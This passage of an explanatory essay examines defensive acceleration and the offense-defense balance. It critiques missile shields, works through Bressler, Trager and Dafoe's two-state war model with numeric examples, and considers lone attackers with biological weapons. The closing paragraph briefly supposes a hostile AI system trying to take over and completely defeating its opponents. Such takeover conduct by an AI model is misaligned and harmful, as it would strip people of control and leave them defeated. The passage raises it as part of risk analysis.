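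The essay sets out the case for this approach before criticizing it. Engineers usually make a technology safer by releasing early versions and fixing problems, but nobody can safely do that with a superhuman AI system whose goals conflict with people's. Forecasts of what a technology will do are also unreliable. Some rules are hard to enforce, such as requirements for safety features on benchtop machines that make DNA. If everyone could easily get vaccines and treatments, an attacker who evaded those rules would still struggle to cause a pandemic.

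This approach doesn't require knowing how large the attackers' advantage is, since better protection can help whether they are slightly ahead or far ahead. It is also compatible with restrictions on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect restrictions to work only temporarily, giving governments time to strengthen infrastructure and store protective equipment. Toner proposes using the adaptation period in much the same way.

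But some investments in defense fail. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, a Cold War American program meant to intercept nuclear missiles. It cost a great deal, and offense remained dominant.

The essay supports careful work on defenses but objects to "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety depends mainly on inventing defensive technology quickly. One objection is that defenses can make relations between states less stable, and missile defense is the standard example. Suppose two rivals have 100 nuclear missiles each, and one builds a shield that stops 80% of incoming missiles. If the other fires all 100, 20 get through. But if the state with the shield strikes first and destroys 90 of its rival's missiles, only two of the remaining ten get through. The rival has good reason to fear the shield because it protects its owner much better if the owner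 strikes first.

Hendrycks and colleagues list, among possible "superweapons", a missile shield that removes an enemy's ability to strike back. Their strategy also relies on some defenses staying weak. They expect great powers to deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage any such project, and that threat is credible only while the projects are vulnerable. They warn that extreme measures to protect a project from the most capable states could increase the risk of escalation.

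The Course Correct also argues that peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation, and calls for more work on political institutions that maintain alliances, investigate dangers and stop threats. It claims that people concerned about catastrophic risk rely too much on defensive technology and too little on these institutions, but it gives no figures for how much money or effort goes to either. Its main example uses invented countries, so it shows that a defense can backfire but gives no evidence of how often real defenses do.

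### When a shift toward defense makes states worse off

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe present a formal model of two identical states that can arm, attack or stay at peace. If they go to war, the loser gets nothing from then on, while the winner gets everything in dispute and the loser's territory, and no longer needs an army because it has no rival left.

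Let each state's yearly income be 1. Each spends a on arms, the disputed issues are worth g a year, and ruling the loser's territory is worth r a year. The war costs the winner c a year, and d is the value today of one unit of income next year. If p is the attacker's chance of winning, attacking a peaceful neighbor pays when:

1 − a + p × (g − c + d × (1 + r)) / (1 − d) > (1 − a + g/2) / (1 − d)

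The left side is the expected value of attacking, and the right side is the value of peace, in which the states divide the disputed issues equally and keep paying for arms. Suppose a is 0.2, g is 0.4, r is 0.5, c is 0.1 and d is 0.9. Attacking is then worth more than peace if the chance of victory is above 56%. If each state had to spend 0.4 on arms instead, peace would be worth less and the threshold would fall to 45%.

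A small offensive advantage does not have to lead to war. Suppose arms cost 0.2 and a state that attacks first wins 53% of the time. Attacking a peaceful neighbor isn't worthwhile, because 53% is below the 56% threshold. But a state that expects its neighbor to attack wins 47% of the time if it waits and 50% if it attacks at the same time, so it attacks too. The same technology and budgets can therefore lead to peace or war, depending on what each state expects of the other. Diplomacy can change those expectations, which supports the essay's view that diplomacy matters.

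Bressler and colleagues find that a strong defensive advantage is best for both states, a strong offensive advantage is second best, and an intermediate balance is worst. Three effects produce this result:

- While peace lasts, a greater offensive advantage forces both states to spend more on arms to deter an attack.
- Extra arms make the most difference to the outcome of a war when neither attack nor defense has an advantage, so states that expect war spend most on it then.
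- Wars end sooner when offense has a large advantage.

In the most detailed version of the model, a war is a series of military operations, each of which can end in stalemate. When defense has a strong advantage, the chance of stalemate is 10 in 11, and a war would take 11 operations on average. When neither side has an advantage, the chance is one in two and the average is two operations. When offense has an equally strong advantage, the chance is one in 11 and the average is 1.1 operations. Wars would be longest when defense is strong, but states would then have little reason to start them.

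Bressler and colleagues use Japan to illustrate the benefits of a decisive victory. More than a century of fighting between warlords ended there around 1600, after large permanent armies and siege cannons had made castles easier to capture. The unified country then had more than 250 years of relative peace. China's warring states had fought for about 250 years before the ruler of Qin conquered his rivals in nine years and unified the country in 221 BC. These cases fit the model but do not test it, because they were chosen to illustrate it.

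If the model is right, Lohn's advice to push toward defense whatever the current balance can fail between states. When offense has a large advantage, a modest shift toward defense could replace a short war with a long one or with an expensive arms race. A shift large enough to give defense a strong advantage would still help both states. To judge a smaller shift, a government would need to know the current balance as well as the direction of the shift.

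The result does not hold if war does so much harm that even certain victory is worse than peace, because no state then has a reason to attack, whatever the balance. In the illustration, this happens when c is above 0.83. Bressler and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons may have put many countries in this position, and that effective missile defense could weaken this protection against attack. In that case, the model would be a reason for caution about missile shields, but not a reason to welcome stronger offense.

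The model also treats the balance as fixed, although armies adapt. Attacks on the Western Front failed throughout 1915, but new tactics and better use of tanks made them far more effective by 1918. Bressler and colleagues add that uniting by agreement is better than conquest, and that their results don't justify conquering the world. A bad government that controlled more territory could be harder to remove. Their preprint had not been peer reviewed when they posted its latest version in October 2024.

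### Attackers who are not states

The objections to defensive acceleration are weaker when the attacker is a lone person or a small group. Such an attacker has no country that could feel threatened by another country's defenses, such as air filters, and diplomats cannot negotiate with someone nobody has identified. The Course Correct accepts that when a lone attacker uses biological weapons, it makes sense to see the rest of society as always the defender. It doesn't extend this view to a well-resourced terrorist group or a hostile AI system, because governments might want to strike first against either.

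The possibility of striking first is a reason not to rely on defenses alone, but it isn't a reason to build fewer of them. Police can still raid a terrorist's laboratory when schools have clean air. The point about institutions still partly applies, because police may need help from several countries to find a small group and its suppliers. A defense aimed at small groups can also affect states. In the earlier example, a state has less reason to hold back from using a pathogen once it has immunized its own people.

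The two-state model gives little reason to favor offense when the attacker is a terrorist. In the model, offense is beneficial because a decisive victory removes the need for arms, but a terrorist cannot take over a country and run it in peace, and a government that catches one terrorist still has to guard against the next. A larger offensive advantage would mean more attacks or worse ones. The harm done by a war may also fail to deter someone who welcomes mass death. A shift toward defense therefore helps against lone attackers whatever the current balance, unless it moves them to a more harmful pathway or makes a war between states more likely.

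In the model, a quick war counts as a fairly good outcome only because the two states are identical, either might win, and the winner's gains count toward their average welfare. An AI system that tried to take over might, like a winning state, defeat its opponents completely and then have no rival to arm against. But people would have no reason to count its gains as their own, and a faster defeat would only leave them less time to respond.
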